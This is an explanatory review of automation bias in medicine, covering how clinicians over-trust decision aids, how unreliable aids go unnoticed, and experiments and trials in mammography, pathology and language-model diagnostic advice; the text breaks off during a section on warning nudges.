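# Automation bias and the late recognition of unreliable AI assistants in medicine

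## What automation bias is, and what it takes to notice a failing aid

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and neglect evidence against it. In medicine the system is usually a decision aid, which is any software that advises a clinician, such as a rule that warns of a drug interaction, a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, or a chatbot that answers questions about treatment. The idea grew out of research on both automated cockpits and hospitals. A related problem is that clinicians may keep trusting a once-accurate aid long after it has become unreliable.

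Many electrocardiographs print a computer's reading next to the heart tracing. Sometimes the computer reports atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) in a patient who does not have it. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, clinicians accepted these wrong readings in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for arrhythmia and clotting.

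An unreliable aid can also go unnoticed. Hospitals run models that score patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers independently tested one that was already in clinical use, its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means ranking every patient with sepsis above every patient without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats this as decay that went undetected in routine use. A single test can't really show whether the model had decayed or had been weak from the start, but either way, daily use of its scores had not revealed the problem.

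### Two kinds of error, and a lapse in checking

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", according to a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Later papers often repeat this definition, among them *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. Two kinds of error follow from the bias. A commission error is following wrong advice, as the clinicians did when they treated a fibrillation that was not there. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

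The standard example of omission comes from mammography. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article, describes a study in which doctors sorted mammograms with a computer's help. When the computer missed an irregularity, a significant number of them also failed to act on it. With ambiguous images, some took the absence of a mark as a reason not to call the woman back. Doctors can therefore treat a missing mark as advice, even where the designers meant it only as the absence of a warning. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

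Complacency is checking an aid less often than its reliability warrants. A radiologist may start out reading every film before looking at the computer's marks and, after a good year, closely study only the films it has marked. She is complacent even on days when every mark is correct and no patient is harmed. Automation bias can affect even someone who does check. A doctor may study the tracing, see the regular small waves that are evidence against atrial fibrillation, and still let the printed diagnosis stand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives three conditions under which people are least likely to catch an imperfect aid's errors: the aid has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds that people can lose track of which tasks the automation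 is handling and which are left to them.

Not everyone draws the same line between automation bias and complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces both to how people divide limited attention. Under heavy mental load, people drop independent checking first. Two systematic reviews are the usual references for medicine. Goddard and colleagues (2012) focused on clinical decision support, which includes the reminders, drug warnings and risk scores built into the patient record. They documented how often automation bias occurs, what makes it more likely and what reduces it, and concluded that relying too heavily on such advice can lead clinicians to adopt wrong judgments. The second review, by Lyell and Coiera (2017), belongs to the same line of work, which treats the core problem as misuse, meaning relying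 on automation more than it merits.

### When following the aid is reasonable

"Beyond what it merits" is the hard part of that definition, because even a clinician who relies on a good aid to the right degree will sometimes make mistakes by following it.

In an invented example, a doctor working alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 85 cases out of 100, an aid does so in 95, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5 cases out of 100. The aid is right in 14.25 of those and the doctor in 4.25, so siding with the aid is the better choice in 77% of disagreements. A doctor who always sides with the aid makes five errors per 100 patients instead of fifteen, but all five will look like automation bias to someone who reads the charts afterwards.

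The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and that the doctor cannot tell which pieces of advice are bad, but neither assumption holds in general. A doctor who sees clear evidence against the printed diagnosis has a reason to overrule it that the averages don't reflect. Without such evidence, deferring to a better judge is sensible and can benefit patients. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

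If the same aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, it is right in only 41% of its disagreements with the doctor. The habit of deferring to it, which used to prevent ten errors per 100 patients, now adds five. The screen looks the same as before. Disagreements rise from 18.5 to 29 per 100 patients, but only a doctor who still forms an opinion before looking at the aid's can notice the increase. Complacency is most harmful here because it removes the doctor's warning to stop relying on the aid.

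A second reason a wrong decision after wrong advice doesn't prove bias is that the doctor might have got the case wrong anyway, as the doctor in the example does 15 times in 100. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers either have the same readers judge the same cases with and without the aid, ideally in shuffled order and with enough time in between to forget them, or randomly assign some clinicians to work without the wrong advice. If 40% of decisions are wrong with the bad advice and 15% without it, the advice accounts for the 25-percentage-point difference.

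That difference shows that the advice changed decisions, but not that the clinicians trusted the aid too much. Showing that they did also requires the cases in which the aid was right. Researchers therefore report both correct-advice uptake (RAIR), the share of cases in which a clinician who was wrong without the aid adopts correct advice, and wrong-advice resistance (RSR), the share in which a clinician who was right without it rejects incorrect advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both correct and incorrect drug-safety alerts in an experiment. Wrong alerts produced omission and commission errors, but people made far fewer errors when the alerts were right. A hospital that switched off such alerts to eliminate automation bias would also lose the protection that correct alerts provide.

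Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 54 never compared people working alone with people working with AI. Favourable results appeared in 121 of the studies, but researchers chose their own measures of success, which could be speed or user acceptance. Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and few followed what happened to patients. Only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on clinicians' own reports of it.

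### The aids now in use, and how they go wrong

The simplest decision aids are alert rules, which people write as explicit conditions. For example, a rule might show a warning when a doctor orders a certain antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. The typical weakness of these rules is a coding fault. If the rule identifies the antibiotic by an internal number and the pharmacy renumbers its list, the rule no longer matches anything and the warning stops. This is a silent failure, a fault that produces no visible sign. It is worse than a rule that fires too often, because clinicians complain about unwanted warnings but nothing prompts them to report missing ones.

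Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate, develop sepsis or return to hospital. They are especially prone to drift, a change in patients, practice, equipment or software that makes a once accurate aid less accurate. For instance, a score may have learned to rate patients as higher risk when they have had a blood test that doctors tend to order when they are worried. If the hospital starts ordering that test for everyone, the score will overestimate risk across the hospital, even though its code hasn't changed.

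AI image readers mark or classify findings on scans, and a new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients can produce scans unlike those they were trained on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may not "fail safely" on such scans. It may keep predicting a low risk of cancer with full confidence, and a busy clinician then stops considering alternatives.

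Language-model assistants, the newest kind, write notes, summarise records and answer clinical questions. Their vendor can replace the underlying model from one week to the next, and a hospital's earlier tests then no longer describe the product it is using. They are also easy to use outside their tested purpose, because the same text box accepts any question. Okumura notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that a model sounds equally assured across subjects, including those its user cannot check. Okumura's own experiment suggests that test results from one setting may be a poor guide to another. Four recent models were given correlations that could not support a causal conclusion. They held back from a causal claim in 91.7 to 100% of trials when the question called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when it called for practical recommendations. The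 six scenarios were about AI adoption in organisations, not medicine, so the figures cannot be applied to clinical use. The result is still a reason for caution there, since clinicians mostly want to know what to do.

### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

Most US hospitals now have predictive AI, meaning statistical or machine-learning models that produce a risk score or a classification. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had such models in the patient record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of these hospitals used them to predict risks for inpatients, while fewer than half used them to recommend treatments. Predictive AI was much more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Generative AI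 came later, and *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in the record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

Imaging tools account for 1,039 of the approved AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list, nearly 80% of the total, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

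Estimates of how many clinicians use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, found that 72% of US doctors surveyed had at least one AI tool in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common application, at 39%, compared with 30% for writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Help with diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. A later survey by West Health and Gallup asked 1,007 clinicians a broader question, whether they had used AI for work at all in the past year. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 89% had, and that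 one in five had received any formal training in it.

TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors, which is a reason to be cautious about the totals. Of doctors' queries, 33.1% concerned treatment and management and 13.9% diagnosis. Doctors often asked about fields other than their own, and about 70% of surgeons' queries had nothing to do with surgery. Quick answers help doctors most in unfamiliar fields, where they are also least able to notice errors.

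British family doctors had been slower to adopt AI when the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners surveyed 2,108 of them in 2025. *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% used AI in clinical work. Of these, 57% used it for notes and 28% for clinical decisions, so roughly 8% of all respondents used it for clinical decisions.

### From the first error to the repair

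Recognition delay is the time from when an aid becomes unreliable to when someone who can act on the problem knows about it. Four things have to happen before anyone fixes the fault, and any of them can take a long time.

A doctor has to make an error that the aid should have caught before anyone can notice that the aid has failed. Suppose a warning about giving a certain antibiotic to patients with failing kidneys stops working on the day the pharmacy renumbers its drug list. No patient is at risk until a doctor orders that drug for someone with failing kidneys and forgets the danger. If the combination is rare, this may take months, and until then the broken aid looks the same as a working one.

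Noticing the error also requires outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards what was true of the patient, and so whether the advice was right. Clinicians often don't get this feedback, because the patient goes home or turns up at a different hospital. Some errors also look like successes. A patient who takes blood thinners for an atrial fibrillation he never had will probably not have a stroke, which is what his doctor would expect if the treatment were working.

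Next, someone has to attribute the error to the aid and not to chance. Kidneys fail for many reasons and doctors forget things, so a broken rule is not the most obvious explanation for a single bad case. Hardly anyone remembers a warning that did not appear. An unexpected change in the override rate (the share of an aid's recommendations that clinicians reject) can raise suspicion, but clinicians can't reject a warning they never see. To find missing warnings, someone has to count how often the warning appears and compare that with how often it should.

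Finally, someone with the authority to repair the aid or switch it off has to learn of the fault and act. The doctor who spots the fault can seldom edit the aid's rules. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their record system, so the repair may have to come from outside the hospital. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 15% of the British family doctors used AI tools they had found themselves, some alongside tools from their practice. If such a tool goes wrong, the practice may have nobody responsible for handling reports of the fault.

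Each delay needs its own remedy. Telling doctors how their patients fared makes errors easier to see, but it doesn't help a doctor who has seen only one odd case tell whether the aid caused it. Counting alerts centrally can reveal a fault before any patient is harmed, but this prevents harm only if the person who reads the counts has the authority to stop the aid.

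## Image reading: what happens when the suggestion is wrong

Radiology and pathology suit experiments on automation bias because researchers can take old images whose diagnosis they know from a biopsy or years of follow-up, attach a wrong suggestion, and watch what specialists do with it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues describe the best-known experiment of this kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The categories range from normal or harmless findings at the low end to suspected cancer at the high end, and they help to decide whether a woman goes home, returns early for another image or has a biopsy.

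The radiologists saw a suggested category next to each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system but actually controlled by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

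| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even the veterans then got fewer than half of the categories right, though there were only five veterans in the study. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the veterans. A wrong category can lead to an unnecessary biopsy if it is too high or a missed cancer if it is too low.

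Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so the inexperienced radiologists' drop from 80% to 20% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if they would have chosen the right category 60% of the time unaided (an invented figure), correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

### What the ten correct suggestions do

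The opening run gave the radiologists a reason to trust the aid, because they could compare each suggestion with their own reading and would mostly have seen agreement. A reader might start with no opinion about an aid's accuracy and then see ten correct suggestions out of ten. A standard rule, which adds one success and one failure to the count, puts the chance that the next suggestion is correct at 11 in 12, or 92%. After the opening run, the aid was right only 70% of the time although nothing on the screen had changed, which makes the experiment a small model of drift.

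Ten cases are also weak evidence of an aid's reliability. An aid that is right only 74% of the time will give ten correct suggestions in a row about once in twenty tries. The radiologists had 40 more mammograms to notice the change, but if they did, it was too late to help their scores much. According to RSNA, they also read faster as the experiment went on, possibly because they checked less or had got used to the software. Dratsch and colleagues had no group that skipped the opening run, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from it.

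*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) offers some evidence that trust carries over from case to case. The researchers gave 68 people, mostly nurses, 21 written cases, each with an AI recommendation. The first four recommendations were correct, but slightly more than half of the 21 were wrong. The more a participant trusted one recommendation, the more they tended to trust the next. Although participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, they accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. The cases were text, not images, the participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their professional credentials, so the results only hint at how radiologists would behave.

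### Why a sham aid doesn't measure harm in practice

An aid that is wrong in 30% of cases gives a laboratory study enough errors to analyze with a few dozen readers. Error rates in real screening are different. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a US comparison in which radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 93.3% of women without cancer. A mammography AI caught 74.4% and correctly cleared 86.3% when the researchers counted only its "elevated risk" results as positive.

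If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, an AI with those figures would raise about 136 false alarms and miss one or two cancers per 1,000 women. It would be wrong about 14% of the time, roughly half as often as the sham. Missed cancers are the more dangerous mistake, but they would be so rare that a radiologist using the AI would get almost no practice in catching them.

Errors are rare, which limits the total harm but doesn't show how often radiologists accept a wrong suggestion when one appears. People check a reliable aid less, so a wrong suggestion could be more persuasive in a clinic than in the experiment. But a radiologist with a real patient may take more care than a volunteer reading old images.

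Planted errors also differ from the ones a real AI makes. The researchers can attach a wrong category to a clear mammogram, whereas a real AI tends to fail on faint or unusual cancers, which a radiologist working alone might miss too. In those cases, the AI contributes less to the radiologist's error, but the radiologist is also less likely to notice that the AI is wrong.

Tests on old images also leave out the making of the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators performed live ultrasound scans on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and the operators' decisions about biopsy did not improve (69.8% correct before they saw its output and 69.2% after). Five patients are too few for a general estimate, but a test that gives every reader the same stored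 image cannot show this variation.

### Cancers that the aid leaves unmarked

Dratsch's sham aid always suggested a category, so the experiment mainly tested commission errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is a modern counterpart to the mammography study of omission errors described earlier. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with Lunit's mistakes, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

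Reading alone, the median reader caught 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI running and those cancers unmarked, the figure fell to 39%.

The AI's mistakes seemed to do no harm on the 14 healthy women. The readers correctly cleared 21% of them alone and 39% with the AI. A likely reason is that the software gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100 and showed every mark that scored 10 or more. The researchers count a low-scoring mark on a normal mammogram as a false alarm, but a radiologist may take the low score as reassurance. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, shows one normal mammogram on which the highest mark scored only 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it alone, and only two did so with the AI.

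The order of the readings could explain part of both results. Every reader worked without the AI first, and both changes were towards recalling fewer women. Readers who had become more lenient by the second round would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Eye-tracking gives some evidence that the AI was responsible, because the readers' gaze settled on fewer points per second when they looked at the unmarked cancers, but the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47).

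The same shift of attention can be useful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and her team, in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately overall. Looking less at unmarked tissue leaves more time for suspicious areas, but radiologists may miss a cancer that the AI did not flag.

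A vendor could reduce omission errors by lowering the threshold for a mark, but the AI would then flag more women and could slow readers down. In the US comparison, counting the AI's intermediate results as positive raised the share of cancers it caught to 94.0% and the share of women it flagged to 41.8%. Taib's readers took 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

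### Whether explanations protect the clinician

A clinician who can see why an aid reached its conclusion might notice when the reason is bad. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic open to review, partly for this reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

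The cases described patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians first judged two cases without AI and then six with an AI model's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and in the other three they came from a model that the researchers had trained to be systematically wrong, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most.

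Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Heatmaps appeared to recover about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians using the biased model less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

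The heatmaps failed to help clinicians even when they highlighted the flaw. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, such as the low bone density common in people over 80. A heatmap shows only which areas the model used, so the clinician has to realise that the coloured area is bone, that bone density is a sign of age, and that the model is therefore basing its diagnosis on age. Jabbour makes a similar point in the university's account, saying that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

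A newer experiment suggests otherwise. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI suggestions, then with suggestions and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before making up their own minds, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it after first reading the mammogram themselves, the rates were 33.9% and 17.2%.

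The effect is large, but everyone saw the heatmaps last, on mammograms they had already read twice, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. The type of error may also matter. Jabbour's heatmaps came from a model whose reasoning was faulty, whereas Pesapane's team changed the suggestions after the model had produced them. If Pesapane's heatmaps still reflected the model's original reading, they could contradict the altered category and give the radiologist a clue that a genuine mistake would not.

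When the advice is mostly good, heatmaps seem to add little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the gain from explanations was not statistically significant. Jabbour's study is the largest of these and the only one to assign heatmaps at random, so hospitals currently have no good reason to rely on heatmaps to expose a faulty model.

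### Correct judgements overturned at the microscope

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to be reliable. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 trained experts make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts estimated again, this time with the output of a real AI model whose predictions were good on about half of the images. In both rounds they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

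This design includes a comparison with unaided estimates, which Dratsch's lacks. Of 560 estimates made with AI, 67 crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an expert's wrong judgement in 29 cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases out of 560 give the study's automation bias rate of 7%.

On average, though, the experts' estimates were more accurate with AI. Their average error was 13.6 percentage points without AI and 11.7 with it when there was no countdown, and 15.3 and 12.2 when there was one. An aid can reduce the average error and still move more patients to the wrong side of a clinically important threshold than to the right side.

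The 7% may understate or overstate automation bias. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Wrong-advice resistance excludes those cases, so the experts would look more vulnerable on that measure. But the study had no group that made the second estimate without AI, and people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. Someone who moved from 24% to 26% for no particular reason, on an image the AI placed above the line, would count as a case of automation bias.

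Overturned judgements were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. They did seem to be worse under time pressure, with final estimates off by 27.8 points with a countdown and 19.4 without one. This gap could be chance, because there were few cases and the spread was wide. By a rough calculation, it is less than one and a half times its standard error.

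The evidence that hurried experts lean more on the AI is firmer, because it draws on all the estimates. If *I* is an expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one, the researchers measure reliance as

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. The formula ignores direction, so an expert who moves away from the AI, from 20% to 10%, still scores 0.25. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same data, also fitted a model that weighs the expert's first estimate against the AI's. The AI's figure counted for almost as much as the expert's own, and for more under time pressure. Experienced and self-assured experts relied on it less.

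Few evaluations of medical AI report overturned judgements, and an overall gain in accuracy can hide them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, that is about 447 more correct diagnoses, which could mean 500 errors corrected and 53 introduced, or 700 corrected and 253 introduced. A hospital would want to know which, because the introduced errors may cluster in one kind of tumour.

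Agreement between the pathologists also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good when they agree on the correct answer, but they will also agree more if they all accept the same wrong suggestion from the aid, and a colleague's second opinion is then less useful as a check.

### Specialists who discount the aid

Several results show doctors giving an aid too little weight, or at least resisting it. The AI rarely moved Rosbach's pathologists across the 25% threshold, whether it was right or wrong, and the researchers concluded that automation bias may not be the main bias in such work.

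*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked one, the number of readings that inexperienced readers called normal fell from 19 of 30 to 7. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19. With about three people in each group, the study can't overturn Dratsch's finding that experienced readers are vulnerable too, but it suggests that their vulnerability depends on the task.

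Under-reliance also occurs outside the laboratory. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a large prospective trial in a European breast screening programme, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute. Women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged were less likely to be recalled than women flagged by radiologists. This difference would be sensible if the AI's flags were less often right, but Dembrower's team worried that it was partly due to reluctance to act on them, and that the programme may have missed some cancers as a result.

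### How an aid can mislead its users and still help patients

Figures from *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a study of liver cancer, make it possible to estimate how accurate an aid must be before it prevents more errors than it causes. On the hardest cases, pathologists were right 76% of the time alone, 94.7% with correct advice and 31.0% with wrong advice. If those rates hold steady, the aid breaks even when it is right in a share *p* of cases such that

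0.947*p* + 0.310(1 − *p*) = 0.76,

which gives *p* = 0.71. An aid that is right in 85% of such cases would raise the pathologists' accuracy to about 85%, even though wrong advice costs them 45 points every time it appears.

On easier cases, doctors were right 91.7% of the time alone, 98.2% with correct advice and 65.4% with wrong advice. An aid would therefore have to be right 80% of the time to break even. Doctors who already do well have less to gain from good advice, so an aid must be more accurate to be worth having. The calculation is approximate because the cases an aid gets wrong are probably harder than average even for an unaided doctor.

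When an AI's advice is always correct, the benefit can be as large as the harm from wrong advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. In 339 responses, the doctors overlooked a subtle pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. After seeing the AI's correct mark, they asked for a CT scan in 211 of those responses, a correct-advice uptake of 62%. Because the AI was right on every image, the experiment could not show the harm that wrong advice causes, as Taib's unmarked cancers did.

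Measuring the net effect in practice takes a trial with real patients. The most informative so far is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. According to Sánchez's summary, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. They correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so false alarms did not increase.

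The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after radiologists had read the mammogram as clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. Screening with AI detected 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI.

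The interval cancers matter most for automation bias. When the AI leaves a visible cancer unmarked and the radiologist misses it too, the woman will often return with symptoms before her next screening. MASAI's count of interval cancers therefore includes such omission errors, however many there were, and the AI group still did at least about as well as the group with two human readers. The rise in sensitivity is less conclusive, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, and finding those raises sensitivity without improving anyone's health. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. It also did not test how well the radiologists would read without AI after working with it, a concern raised by a colonoscopy study.

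MASAI's totals can't show how many cancers a radiologist would have caught without the AI. To find out, researchers would have to take the earlier mammograms of the women with interval cancers, find the tumours that were already visible but that the AI had left unmarked, and have radiologists read those mammograms afresh without the AI. That would give a hospital a figure for omission errors in real screening, where they are too rare for any one radiologist to count.

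## Chatbot advice on diagnosis: the randomised trials

While an image reader gives a radiologist a mark or a category, a chatbot gives a doctor a diagnosis with reasons, in fluent prose, for any patient the doctor describes. According to *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' scores on written cases when Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested it in 2024. The model working alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary reference tools, so the doctors given the model left a lot of good advice unused. More recent meta-analyses, published in 2026, found that clinicians with a language model do better on average on several measures of diagnosis, although the size of the effect varies and the studies have a substantial risk of bias, according to *AI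 Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026).

Good models make few mistakes on written cases, so researchers studying how bad advice affects doctors often write the mistakes themselves.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). For every vignette, the doctors could open or ignore a recommendation from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and they could also use conventional references.

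Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

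These averages understate the effect, because even the second group got sound advice half of the time. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, 23 points less than the doctors with good advice. Some of the second group also never saw the errors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been closer to 33 points.

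The course did not make doctors immune to flawed advice, but everyone had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Like Dratsch's mammography experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so the gap between its groups combines the harm from flawed advice with the loss of help from correct advice. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a trial by Teng and colleagues that included a group without AI, alongside groups with reliable and flawed advice. However, its participants were 111 students who had not yet begun clinical training and had far less knowledge than doctors to help them resist a plausible error.

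Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* summarises a study by Gaube and colleagues, which found that wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a newer randomised study of internal medicine faculty, in which physicians adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human had written them. Doctors are used to taking specialists' advice, and perhaps they treat a chatbot as another specialist. However, a model's error can mislead more doctors than a specialist's mistaken belief, because every doctor who describes a similar patient to the model may get the same wrong advice.

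### A traffic light beside the advice

Software might warn doctors about bad recommendations that they cannot spot themselves. The same team tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), in which 72 doctors with some AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The doctors again worked on six vignettes. This time both groups received recommendations with errors in three of the vignettes, but only one group received warnings.

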